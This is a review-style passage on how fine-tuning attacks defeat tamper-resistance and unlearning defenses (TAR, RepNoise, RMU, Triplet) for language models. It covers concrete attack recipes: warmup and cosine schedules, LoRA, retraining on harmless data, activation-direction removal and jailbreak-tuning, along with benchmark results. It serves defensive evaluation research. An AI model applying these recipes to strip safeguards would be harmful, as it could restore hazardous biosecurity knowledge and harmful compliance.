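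This error may have weakened the original attack, since part of every update went toward predicting questions and filler. It cannot explain all of RepNoise's apparent resistance, because the same faulty code usually broke the undefended model and sometimes broke the defended one too. The two programs are also harder to compare because they generated test answers differently. The original code always picked the most probable token, while Qi and colleagues' version picked tokens with some randomness. But each version tested the defended and undefended models in the same way, so this difference does not affect the finding that the standard trainer brought the two models to about the same score.

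Qi and colleagues found two further problems in the RepNoise data. About 75% of the examples in the harmfulness test also appeared in the data used to train and attack the defense. It is unclear which side this overlap favored, because both the defender and the attacker had trained on most of the test examples. BeaverTails also contains repeated questions and answers with conflicting safety labels, and Rosati and colleagues had selected examples by individual labels rather than by majority vote. Qi and colleagues kept the flawed datasets for these reruns so that their results would be comparable with the published ones.

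The standard trainer also generally produced steadier and stronger attacks on TAR. Answer-only training cannot explain this, because Qi and colleagues computed the loss on all the text except the padding to match the original TAR setup.

These results matter for how researchers choose their test attacks. A person who wants to retrain a downloaded model will most likely start with a well-documented program that thousands of others have debugged. A researcher who tests a defense with a custom program may be using a weaker attack than real attackers would use. Bugs in training code tend to make a model learn poorly. In a test of tamper resistance, that looks like a successful defense, so the researcher has less reason to look for the bug.

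### A longer warmup and a gradual decay

Qi and colleagues next changed the learning rate schedule of one of the original attacks on TAR. That attack raised the rate over 30 warmup steps and then held it constant. The new version used 100 warmup steps and then lowered the rate along a cosine curve. Everything else stayed the same, including the data, the batch size of 64, the peak rate of 0.00002 and the 1,000 training steps.

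The learning rate at step $t$ of the new attack is

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{t}{W} & \text{for } t \le W \\[2ex] \dfrac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\dfrac{\pi\,(t-W)}{T-W}\right) & \text{for } t > W \end{cases}$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak rate, $W$ is the number of warmup steps (100) and $T$ is the total number of steps (1,000). The rate reaches its peak at step 100, falls to half the peak by step 550 and is zero at the end.

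With the original schedule, results varied widely from run to run, and the attack sometimes failed. With the new schedule, the attack consistently restored most of the model's WMDP score, even in the original TAR code. Using the standard trainer improved the attack further. The following table compares the published and repeated results for all five attacks, each run for 1,000 steps on the same hazardous biology text.

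| Attack on TAR | Batch size | Warmup | Rate after warmup | Published WMDP result | Result in the reruns |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Full training | 32 | None | Constant | Near guessing | Above 60% in the best of five runs |
| Full training | 64 | None | Constant | About 45% | Above 60% in the best of five runs |
| Full training | 64 | 30 steps | Constant | Near guessing | Above 60% in the best of five runs |
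| LoRA | 64 | None | Constant | Safeguard largely broken | Safeguard largely broken |
| Full training | 64 | 100 steps | Cosine decay | Not in the original tests | Score largely restored in a consistent way |

The new attack did better than the original with no additional training and a gentler schedule. The sum of the learning rates over a run roughly measures how aggressively an attack updates the weights. That sum is equivalent to about 985 steps at the peak rate for the original schedule and about 500 for the new one. An evaluator who assumes that a more aggressive attack is always a stronger test would have missed this attack.

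Both changes are ordinary, and Zloczower and colleagues use both in their attacks. The original tests of TAR left out the setting that mattered, though they covered many others.

### Why a gentle start defeats TAR

To find out why the schedule made such a difference, Qi and colleagues recorded two quantities at every step of the attacks. One was the attacker's loss. The other was the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, which shows how steeply the loss changes around the current weights. They compared two of the original attacks with their new one. In the original attacks, the following seems to happen:

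1. The attacker computes the first gradients on the TAR model, and they are extremely large.
2. The learning rate is already at its full value, or reaches it soon, so the first updates change the weights in ways the attacker did not intend.
3. The loss rises sharply, although each update is supposed to lower it.
4. The attacker spends the remaining steps training a damaged model, which may or may not recover the hazardous knowledge in time.

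Qi and colleagues measured the large gradients and the jump in the loss, but they only suspect that the early updates damage the model. The suspicion is plausible because TAR trains the model to remain in a high-entropy state after an attack. Such damage could also help explain why the random seed matters so much, since the seed determines which examples the attacker uses in those first few steps.

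AdamW rescales the gradient for each weight, so the first update moves almost every weight by about the learning rate, however large the gradients are. A change of 0.00002 to one weight is tiny, but the attack changes eight billion weights by that much at once, in a region where the loss is very steep, so the combined effect can be large.

A longer warmup makes these early updates smaller. Over the first 30 steps, an attack without warmup makes 30 full-size updates. With a 30-step warmup, the updates add up to about 15 full-size ones, and with a 100-step warmup, to fewer than five. The attacker can then leave the steep region in many small updates, correcting the direction after each one.

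The recorded losses fit this explanation. With the 100-step warmup, the early jump largely disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly to zero. Qi and colleagues changed the warmup and the later decay together, so their test does not show how much each contributed to the final WMDP score. But the change in the early jump must come from the warmup, because the decay begins only after step 100.

The smooth fall also contrasts with the original TAR paper's 1,000-step attack, in which the loss never went below 7. Tamirisa and colleagues adopted the entropy objective to stop attackers from recovering after the first few steps, but Qi and colleagues conclude that the finished defense may still depend on what happens in those steps.

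A loss of zero overstates what the attacker learned, because a large model could memorize much of the hazardous biology set during the attack. The set contained 6,046 examples, so 1,000 steps in batches of 64 pass through it more than ten times. The WMDP score, which also recovered, is better evidence because it comes from separate questions.

The defense training may have left this gap open. A later version of the TAR paper lists the six simulated attacks for the biosecurity model. Each lasted 64 steps and had no warmup, starting at its full learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.00004. The model therefore learned to resist attacks that start at their full learning rate. The new attack reaches its peak learning rate at step 100, after all the simulated attacks would have ended.

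This was a very simple adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues looked at how the defense stopped an attacker, guessed that it depended on unstable training, and stabilized training with a standard method.

### LoRA

The schedule change exposed a weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had not reported, but they had already disclosed that the safeguard was weak against LoRA. One of their LoRA attacks largely broke it, while a full-training attack with the same data, learning rate, batch size and number of steps had reached only about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated the LoRA attack and got the same result.

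Tamirisa and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 on all the main weight matrices. For Llama 3 8B, this means training about 42 million parameters, or roughly half a percent of the model. The attack that worked better would therefore also be the natural first choice for someone with limited hardware.

The two groups disagree about how much this should count against the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues expected future work to close the gap easily. Qi and colleagues point out that the original paper did not emphasize the result in its security claims, and argue that LoRA's success could count as a failure of the defense if attackers are allowed to use LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues had included LoRA in their own test attacks, so they had treated it as a tool attackers could use. They may still be right that the gap is easy to close, but showing this would require a new version of the defense.

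### The revised claim for TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues later revised their paper. In the new abstract, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning instead of thousands. They also changed the tests behind the claim:

| | August 2024 version | Revised version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Test attacks on the biosecurity model | 28 | 26 |
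| Test attacks on each of the other two models | 24 | 24 |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Longest attack | 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| LoRA attacks on the biosecurity model | 2 | 2 |

The count fell from 28 to 26 because the revised list has two attacks on the separate hazardous dataset instead of four, and neither runs for 5,000 steps.

An appendix to the revised paper, written in reply to Qi and colleagues, attributes the misleading results to the data loader, which had overridden the random seeds. The test attacks therefore presented examples in orders already used during the defense training. This matches the fault that Qi and colleagues had found in the code.

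The fault made the original tests easier for the defense than they appeared. Many of the test attacks used the same biology text as the simulated attacks. If the order was also the same, a test attack could start with a sequence of batches that the model had already learned to resist. The results would then be weak evidence that the defense withstands an attacker who shuffles the data differently, as standard training programs do by default.

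According to the appendix, results also vary after 500 steps. In the revised tests, Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack with three seeds and reported the average. This is clearly better than using seeds that had no effect, but an average can still hide a successful attack.

The revised tests also leave out the schedule that worked reliably for Qi and colleagues, which combines a 100-step warmup with a cosine decay. The longest warmup in the revised tests is still 30 steps, used in three of the 26 biosecurity attacks. Some attacks repeatedly lower the learning rate and raise it again. The revised defense training does not simulate LoRA attacks either.

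The narrower claim is easier to defend than the original. Qi and colleagues ran their TAR attacks for 1,000 steps, so their final scores do not directly contradict a claim about 500 steps. Resistance for a few hundred steps would also be a real improvement over older unlearning methods such as LLMU. But the revised claim has not been tested against the kind of attack that defeated the original. A direct test would run the attack with the 100-step warmup for 500 steps, using many seeds, and report the highest score.

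## Changing the question format and the training data

The attacks with new seeds and schedules broke TAR's safeguard and restored the model's WMDP score, but they trained the model on hazardous biology text. They therefore do not show whether the model still had the knowledge or relearned it from that text. This matters because an attacker may recover hidden knowledge quickly and without any hazardous text. Qi and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by asking the same questions in another format, with no training, and by retraining the defended models on harmless data.

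### The same questions in a chat format

Developers train chat models on conversations formatted with a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The standard WMDP test leaves the template out. It gives the model the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", then counts whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else.

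The first TAR biosecurity checkpoint scored 24.0% on this test, about what guessing would produce. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama 3's chat template and graded the model's whole answer. Either OpenAI's GPT-4o or people extracted the chosen option from the text, and an answer that did not settle on an option counted as wrong. The checkpoint scored above 45% with both methods. Guessing on 1,273 questions would almost always give a score between 21% and 29%, so luck cannot explain the result. The undefended model scores 71.1% in the standard format. The defended model had therefore kept a substantial part of the knowledge it was supposed to lose, and anyone could reach that part without further training.

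The first-token score did not detect this partly because it uses only the first token of the response. In the chat format, the model often begins with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", so all four letters are improbable as the first token, and their ranking poorly predicts the option the model gives later. Even the undefended model's first-token score fell from 71.1% to 56.5% with the chat template, although its knowledge had not changed.

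The safeguard's effect was also stronger in some formats than in others. The standard test omits the special token that marks the beginning of a text in Llama 3. Adding it raised the first checkpoint's score from 24.0% to 39.8%, with the usual scoring and no chat template. The following table gives the first-token scores on the WMDP biosecurity questions, including the second checkpoint's.

| Question format | Undefended model | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
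|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| With the opening marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| With the chat template | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| With both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

The free-text test used both the template and the opening marker. With both, the first checkpoint's first-token score was 35.4%, so the change of format added about 11 points. Reading the whole answer added roughly another ten.

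Many developers of unlearning methods rely on tests of this kind. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that those whose methods change a model's weights generally assume that its answers to a set of test questions are enough to reveal any remaining knowledge.

The chat-format result shows that TAR's safeguard was incomplete before any attack began. The published tests measured recovery from a starting score of 24.0%, which understated the knowledge already in the model. The result does not contradict TAR's durability claim, which was about changes to the weights.

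### The second checkpoint and its side effects

Tamirisa and colleagues released the second checkpoint in October 2024, after removing stray biology text from the instruction-following part of the retain set. Because of that text, TAR had trained the first model to keep some biology knowledge while removing other biology knowledge. Instruction data is usually written as conversations, which may be why the chat format recovered the knowledge.

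The second checkpoint did not have this gap. Its first-token score stayed between 24% and 28% in every format, and Qi and colleagues found no jump when they scored its whole answers. But it also had trouble with harmless biology. The researchers asked it 100 basic questions that GPT-4o had written and they had checked, such as "What is microbiology?" It often answered with unrelated word fragments in several languages, mixed with pieces of code.

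To measure this, they calculated the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens GPT-2 would be choosing among at each position, so fluent text has a low value. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first checkpoint and 16.4 for the second. With the opening marker added, the second checkpoint's average rose to 91.6, while the undefended model's fell slightly to 3.4.

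Both checkpoints had also lost much of their ability in subjects unrelated to biology. The largest loss was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The undefended model solved 74.4% of the problems, the first checkpoint 1.5%, and the second 4.8%. The corrected retain set did not cause this loss, because the first checkpoint, which was trained without it, scored even lower than the second.

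| Test | Undefended model | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, math word problems | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval, programming problems | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEX-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

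These figures are favorable to TAR because Qi and colleagues ran the tests with and without the opening marker and reported the better result for each model. With the marker, the second checkpoint solved none of the HumanEval problems.

The original TAR paper reported a loss of 10 to 12 percentage points on unrelated MMLU subjects, yet Tamirisa and colleagues still describe the method as preserving the model's capabilities. The damage looked moderate on MMLU because a model only has to rank four letters, whereas GSM8K requires several coherent sentences and a final answer in a set form. Some of the failures could be formatting errors, but the published examples show answers that turn into nonsense. Scoring only the letters hid that the first checkpoint still had the knowledge and that both checkpoints had lost the ability to write coherently.

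In the last two rows of the table, both TAR checkpoints answered more harmful requests than the undefended model did. Qi and colleagues suggest that the defense training undid part of the model's earlier refusal training.

The garbled answers also make the second checkpoint's low WMDP score harder to interpret. A model that breaks down on any biology prompt will score near 25% whether or not its weights still contain the knowledge. Retraining on harmless data can help show whether they do.

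### Retraining on harmless data

The reasoning behind this test is that if a model has lost a set of facts, training it on text that does not contain them cannot bring them back. If its answers recover anyway, the training must have uncovered something that was still in the weights.

For TAR, Qi and colleagues trained the second checkpoint on the 42,426 biology examples in the retain set. They ran 1,000 steps in batches of 64, about one and a half passes through the data, with the 100-step warmup and cosine decay that had worked on hazardous text. This largely restored the WMDP biosecurity score with both the original TAR code and the standard trainer.

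The original claim for TAR covered this kind of attack, since two of the 28 test attacks on the biosecurity model trained only on retain data. The revised claim covers only attacks of hundreds of steps, so it does not cover one this long.

Rosati and colleagues claimed that RepNoise removes harmful information in a way that makes it difficult to recover by fine-tuning, but their main attacks used harmful data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 100 harmless examples, for about 50 steps each. One set contained no harmful requests but taught the model a persona that follows every instruction. The other came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and two members of the team had helped select it for an earlier study of harmless data that weakens refusals. Training on such examples could largely restore the model's harmful answers on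 BeaverTails, HEX-PHI and SORRY-Bench.

### Whether the harmless data could have taught the answers

The argument fails if the supposedly unrelated data shares content with the removed topic. For RepNoise this is unlikely, since the 100 examples contained no harmful requests. But answering harmful questions is a behavior, not a body of facts that a model has or lacks. One BeaverTails question asks for a list of rude words, which takes only common knowledge and a tendency to reply. The harmless examples may have restored the model's tendency to answer questions in general, including harmful ones. The result shows that RepNoise is easy to undo, but it is weaker evidence about what information remained in the activations.

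The objection is more serious for TAR. The retain set consists of biology text, and the WMDP questions are designed to test knowledge that borders on the hazardous. A model could learn some answers from general biology, or enough to rule out wrong options. Qi and colleagues call the retain set irrelevant to biological weapons, but they did not measure how much it overlaps with the test questions. A direct check would be to take a model that never learned the hazardous material, such as one pretrained on filtered data, and train it on the same retain set. Any rise in its score would show how much a model can learn from that text alone.

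Another of their results suggests that overlap explains only part of the recovery. The TAR biosecurity model had also lost accuracy on the WMDP chemistry and cybersecurity questions, which the defense did not target. With some settings and seeds, training on the biology retain set restored these scores too. Biology text can hardly teach a model about cybersecurity, so at least some of the recovery must come from repairing a damaged ability to answer. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that all the biosecurity knowledge was still there.

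### Ten examples against an unlearned model

A smaller attack dataset leaves less room for overlap. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, retrained unlearned models on as few as five examples. Three members of the team also worked on the study by Qi and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent. The main target was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP. RMU minimizes

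$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2$$

where $M_\theta(t)$ stands for the model's activations for a token $t$ at a chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ for those of the original model, and $\mathbf{u}$ for a fixed noise vector. The constant $c$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text toward the noise, while the second keeps the activations for other text where they were.

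Łucki and colleagues used the public RMU version of Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight chat model. For comparison, they trained one version with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the correct answers to hazardous questions, and another with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of refusal training. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA, making three passes over the examples with one example per step, so ten examples took 30 steps. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

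| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before retraining | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Training on the ten harmless biology texts restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, and MMLU scores fell by less than two percentage points. Overlap between the texts and the test questions cannot plausibly explain this recovery. The RMU model's score rose by 31.7 percentage points, or about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273, so each text would have had to supply about 40 of them.

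Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's score to 64.7% without changing any weights, by removing one direction from the activations at each layer. This method gives the model no new text to learn from. They describe RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once hazardous terms appear in a prompt, RMU distorts the activations for all the tokens that follow. If the safeguard depends on this kind of trigger, a short round of training may be enough to disable it, which would explain the fast recovery.

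Li and colleagues had mainly closed models in mind and did not claim that RMU withstands retraining. According to Łucki and colleagues, Li's team reported that fine-tuning on the whole forget set could bring the capabilities back. That result was compatible with real removal, because the forget set contains the removed material. Recovery from ten harmless examples is much harder to reconcile with real removal.

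The evidence against NPO is weaker. Ten examples restored only about two thirds of the accuracy it had removed. Those examples were multiple-choice questions with answers, so they also gave the model practice at the kind of question NPO had taught it not to answer. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully, but with that much biology text, it is more plausible that they learned something new rather than recovered what had been removed. Łucki and colleagues see signs that NPO unlearns more deeply than RMU but reduces general ability more. NPO lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%. They describe NPO's value for removing hazardous knowledge as unexplored before their study, so their results did not test a published durability claim.

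### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, dealt with the overlap problem by choosing facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. Knowing when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, for instance, does not help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. Their test has three steps:

1. The researchers apply an unlearning method to a whole collection of such facts.
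2. They retrain the model on four fifths of the collection.
3. They test it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining did not include.

If the unlearning erased the facts, the model should do no better than chance on the remaining fifth. If it instead suppressed the whole class of facts, retraining on some of them may also restore the rest.

They define removal in terms of information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

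$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the untrained facts as an approximation.

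Most of Deeb and Roger's experiments used Llama 3 8B and three collections of facts that the model had learned in pretraining. One contained events of the 20th century and their years. Another came from MMLU, grouped by subject so that the model was trained on some groups and tested on another. The third was a reduced version of WMDP. They removed duplicates and questions that relied on the same facts, which cut 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for evaluation.

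They tested RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set) and training on incorrect answers. Their main measure was the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Because the original model is retrained too, practice with the question format cannot by itself explain a high rate. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the rate was at least 88% for every method on all three collections. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%, retraining recovered most of the removed years.

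The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone gives a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 75% and the unlearned model scores 66% after retraining, the recovery rate is 88%, but a model that only guessed would have a rate of 33%. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model recovered 82%, so unlearning was still far from removing the knowledge.

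To check that training on some facts does not teach others, Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years at random. They took a model that had never seen these facts and trained it on four fifths of them. It scored 31.2% on the rest, which is close to guessing, especially since this was the highest score from several settings. This control applies only to the invented birth years. For the other datasets, the case against overlap depends on how carefully the researchers chose and separated the facts.

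They also tested whether retraining would recover knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to hide some of the birthdays while changing only the second half. The second step left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged, so the information was still there. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

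RepNoise did no better than the ordinary unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger took the released RepNoise model, divided the original defense data into parts with little shared content, and searched widely over learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. Retraining on some parts recovered as much accuracy on the others as it did in a model without RepNoise. This is stronger evidence against the claim that RepNoise removes information than recovery after training the model to adopt a persona that obeys every instruction.

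Two unlearning methods, however, largely resisted retraining when Deeb and Roger first taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and incorrect answers, though retraining still undid RMU. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25% for a model that had learned nearly all the birthdays. In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining had recovered the birthdays, but some names had appeared twice with different dates. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to remove the duplicates, and the result changed.

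They suspect that fine-tuning stores new facts more superficially than pretraining, which would make the facts easier to erase. They tested only one set of facts taught this way, but the difference matters because some unlearning benchmarks also teach a model fictional facts and then remove them. A method that passes such a test may still fail on what the model learned in pretraining, which includes the hazardous knowledge that developers want to remove. Low recovery does not prove that a method removed the facts, because it could have hidden each one in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others.

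## Testing many defenses with the same attacks

Most retests so far covered one or two defenses, and each research group chose its own attacks, models and metrics. Comparing defenses across these studies is unreliable, since a defense may look stronger only because its testers used a weaker attack. Three studies avoid this problem by running the same attacks on many models.

### Eight unlearning methods

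Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to remove biosecurity knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints per method and added the TAR-v2 model released by Tamirisa and colleagues, for a total of 65 models. The methods include RMU, TAR and RepNoise, which they adapted from preventing harmful answers to removing knowledge. Two others are representation rerouting (RR), or circuit breaking, which trains the model to replace its usual activations for hazardous text with unrelated ones, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to behave as if it had never learned the subject.

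The researchers ran 11 attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself: two disturbed its activations, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The three fine-tuning attacks were LoRA on Wikipedia text, LoRA on biology papers, and full training on biology papers, with nine combinations of settings in all.

To rank the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

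$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the unlearned one, $W$ the WMDP biosecurity score and $U$ a measure of general ability. Half of $U$ comes from MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, and the rest from MMLU and a similar multiple-choice test. A model scores 1 if it only guesses on the hazardous questions and has lost no general ability. TAR lowered the WMDP score by 42 percentage points but also lowered general ability by 38, so its score is 0.09.

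The table shows the highest-scoring checkpoint for each method. The original model scored 70% on the WMDP questions and 7.8 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP before attack | WMDP after best prompt attack | WMDP after best tampering attack | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
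| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |

For every method except TAR, the best tampering attack restored at least 70% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. RR had the highest unlearning score but lost nearly all of its protection. ELM had the second-highest score, but after the attack it did as well on the hazardous questions as the original model. Five of the methods ended with accuracies between 64% and 67% on these questions, too close for their order to mean much.

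### How few steps were enough

Che and colleagues state in their abstract that fine-tuning can easily undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. The settings in their appendix only partly support this. Five of the nine fine-tuning runs took 16 steps or fewer, but one took 25 and three took 50, so the best tampering result for a given method may come from a run of up to 50 steps.

The shortest run, a single training step on one batch of 64 biology papers from the retain set, shows that the general conclusion is still correct. It raised the WMDP scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 percentage points. So much recovery from so little text again suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

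Only TAR held up against the fine-tuning. According to the paper's text, one of the nine runs raised the TAR model's WMDP score by more than 10 points, although the largest gain in the results table is 8. Che and colleagues call this robustness unremarkable because the model had trouble writing fluently.

The attacks were also short enough to favor TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues trained it against simulated attacks of 64 steps, and none of the test attacks lasted longer than 50. The listed settings also don't include a warmup. Qi and colleagues reliably broke TAR with a 1,000-step attack that had a 100-step warmup. The two results are compatible because TAR can withstand a few dozen ordinary steps and still fail against a longer attack that starts more gently.

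### Why prompt attacks are a poor substitute

Resistance to jailbreak prompts is easier to test than tamper resistance, but it can be a misleading guide to it. On the RR model, the best prompt attack raised the WMDP score by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed an attack that it kept secret from the researchers who built the defenses, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models.

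Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a large set of results, and found that three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of the 11 attacks. The most important pattern separated LoRA and full training on biology papers from all the other attacks. A model's results on the other attacks are therefore a poor predictor of how well it will resist this kind of fine-tuning.

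They repeated the comparison with nine released versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight of them, including the refusal version of TAR and an RR model, had refusal training, and the ninth was deliberately uncensored. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 64 harmful examples and 16 steps. All the safety-training methods were vulnerable to tampering.

### How TamperBench finds the worst case

Che and colleagues used the same few attack settings on every model. This makes the comparison even, but a setting that suits one model may be poor for another. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues instead search for good attack settings separately for each model. They test 21 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose weights the defenses' developers released.

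The nine tampering threats cover accidents and deliberate attacks. Two fine-tune the model on ordinary books, with LoRA or full training, to test whether this accidentally weakens its refusals. Two more use harmful question-answer pairs, and a fifth uses a French translation of them. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests written in the style of jailbreak prompts. The last adjusts the numerical form of the prompt inside the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

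For each model and each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, the program Optuna runs 40 trials. In each trial, it chooses a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.001, a length between 16 and 1,024 steps, a schedule, a prompt format and, for LoRA, a rank. It then measures the attacked model's StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro scores and uses the results so far to pick promising settings for the next trial. With 21 models, that makes 6,720 attack runs. The prompt-adjustment attack is run without this search because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning.

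After the 40 trials, the researchers discard any in which the model lost more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score and keep the most harmful of the rest. A model's worst case is the most harmful of these results across all nine threats.

The search optimizes only for a high StrongREJECT score, because the researchers apply the capability limit afterward. Optuna may use many trials on settings that ruin the model, like those that badly damaged Qwen3-8B. A search that also optimized for capability might find stronger attacks, so the published figures are best read as lower limits on what an attacker can achieve.

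### Which attacks did the most damage

In the latest version of *TamperBench*, the worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe threat. One form, competing objectives, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. It sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to be cautious.

In the February 2026 version, the jailbreak-tuning data was 98% harmless, as if the attacker had to get it past a company's moderation. Hossain and colleagues later switched to entirely harmful data, because someone who holds the weights has no moderation to evade. More data can also make an attack stronger. When they increased the harmful data for a LoRA attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 64 examples to 3,000, the best StrongREJECT scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

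Some models look more resistant than they are because they write worse answers. After deliberate attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion weights, averaged a score of 0.76, and the 8-billion-weight version averaged 0.84. But the two refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

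### Triplet's lead and how it disappeared

Triplet trains a model to give different harmful prompts similar activations, so that it cannot produce a detailed answer to any of them. Simko and colleagues designed it to defend against attacks on the prompt and its numerical form, not fine-tuning. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues nevertheless named it the leading defense in *TamperBench*, because it substantially lowered average harmfulness after deliberate attacks with little loss of capability.

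In the latest version, which calls the method CRL, that advantage is gone:

| StrongREJECT score after deliberate attacks | February 2026 version | Latest version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average, undefended model | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Average, Triplet | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Worst case, undefended model | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Worst case, Triplet | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Even in February, an attacker who tried all the attacks on Triplet and kept the most harmful result would have ended up with a model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Triplet's lower average meant only that the attacker might have to search longer. In the latest version, Triplet no longer makes that search harder. After deliberate attacks, it refuses roughly one request in ten, about the same as the undefended model.

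The stronger attack data is the most likely reason for the change. In February, the LoRA attack used 64 harmful examples, and only about 100 of the 5,000 jailbreak-tuning examples were harmful. The latest attacks use 1,350 examples, all of them harmful except in the tests of accidental damage. But other parts of the test also changed, including the size of the MMLU-Pro sample, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

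Triplet's lead already looked fragile in February. When Hossain and colleagues allowed attacks to reduce MMLU-Pro scores by up to 20% instead of 10%, the Triplet model's harmfulness score rose by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. Some of its apparent resistance therefore depended on how much capability loss they allowed.

The choice of grader also affects the ranking. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, Triplet and the undefended model both average 0.85. With a smaller grader that runs locally, Triplet scores 0.70 and the undefended model scores 0.76. A reader who saw only the smaller grader's scores might conclude that Triplet gives modest protection.

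### What TAR gained and lost

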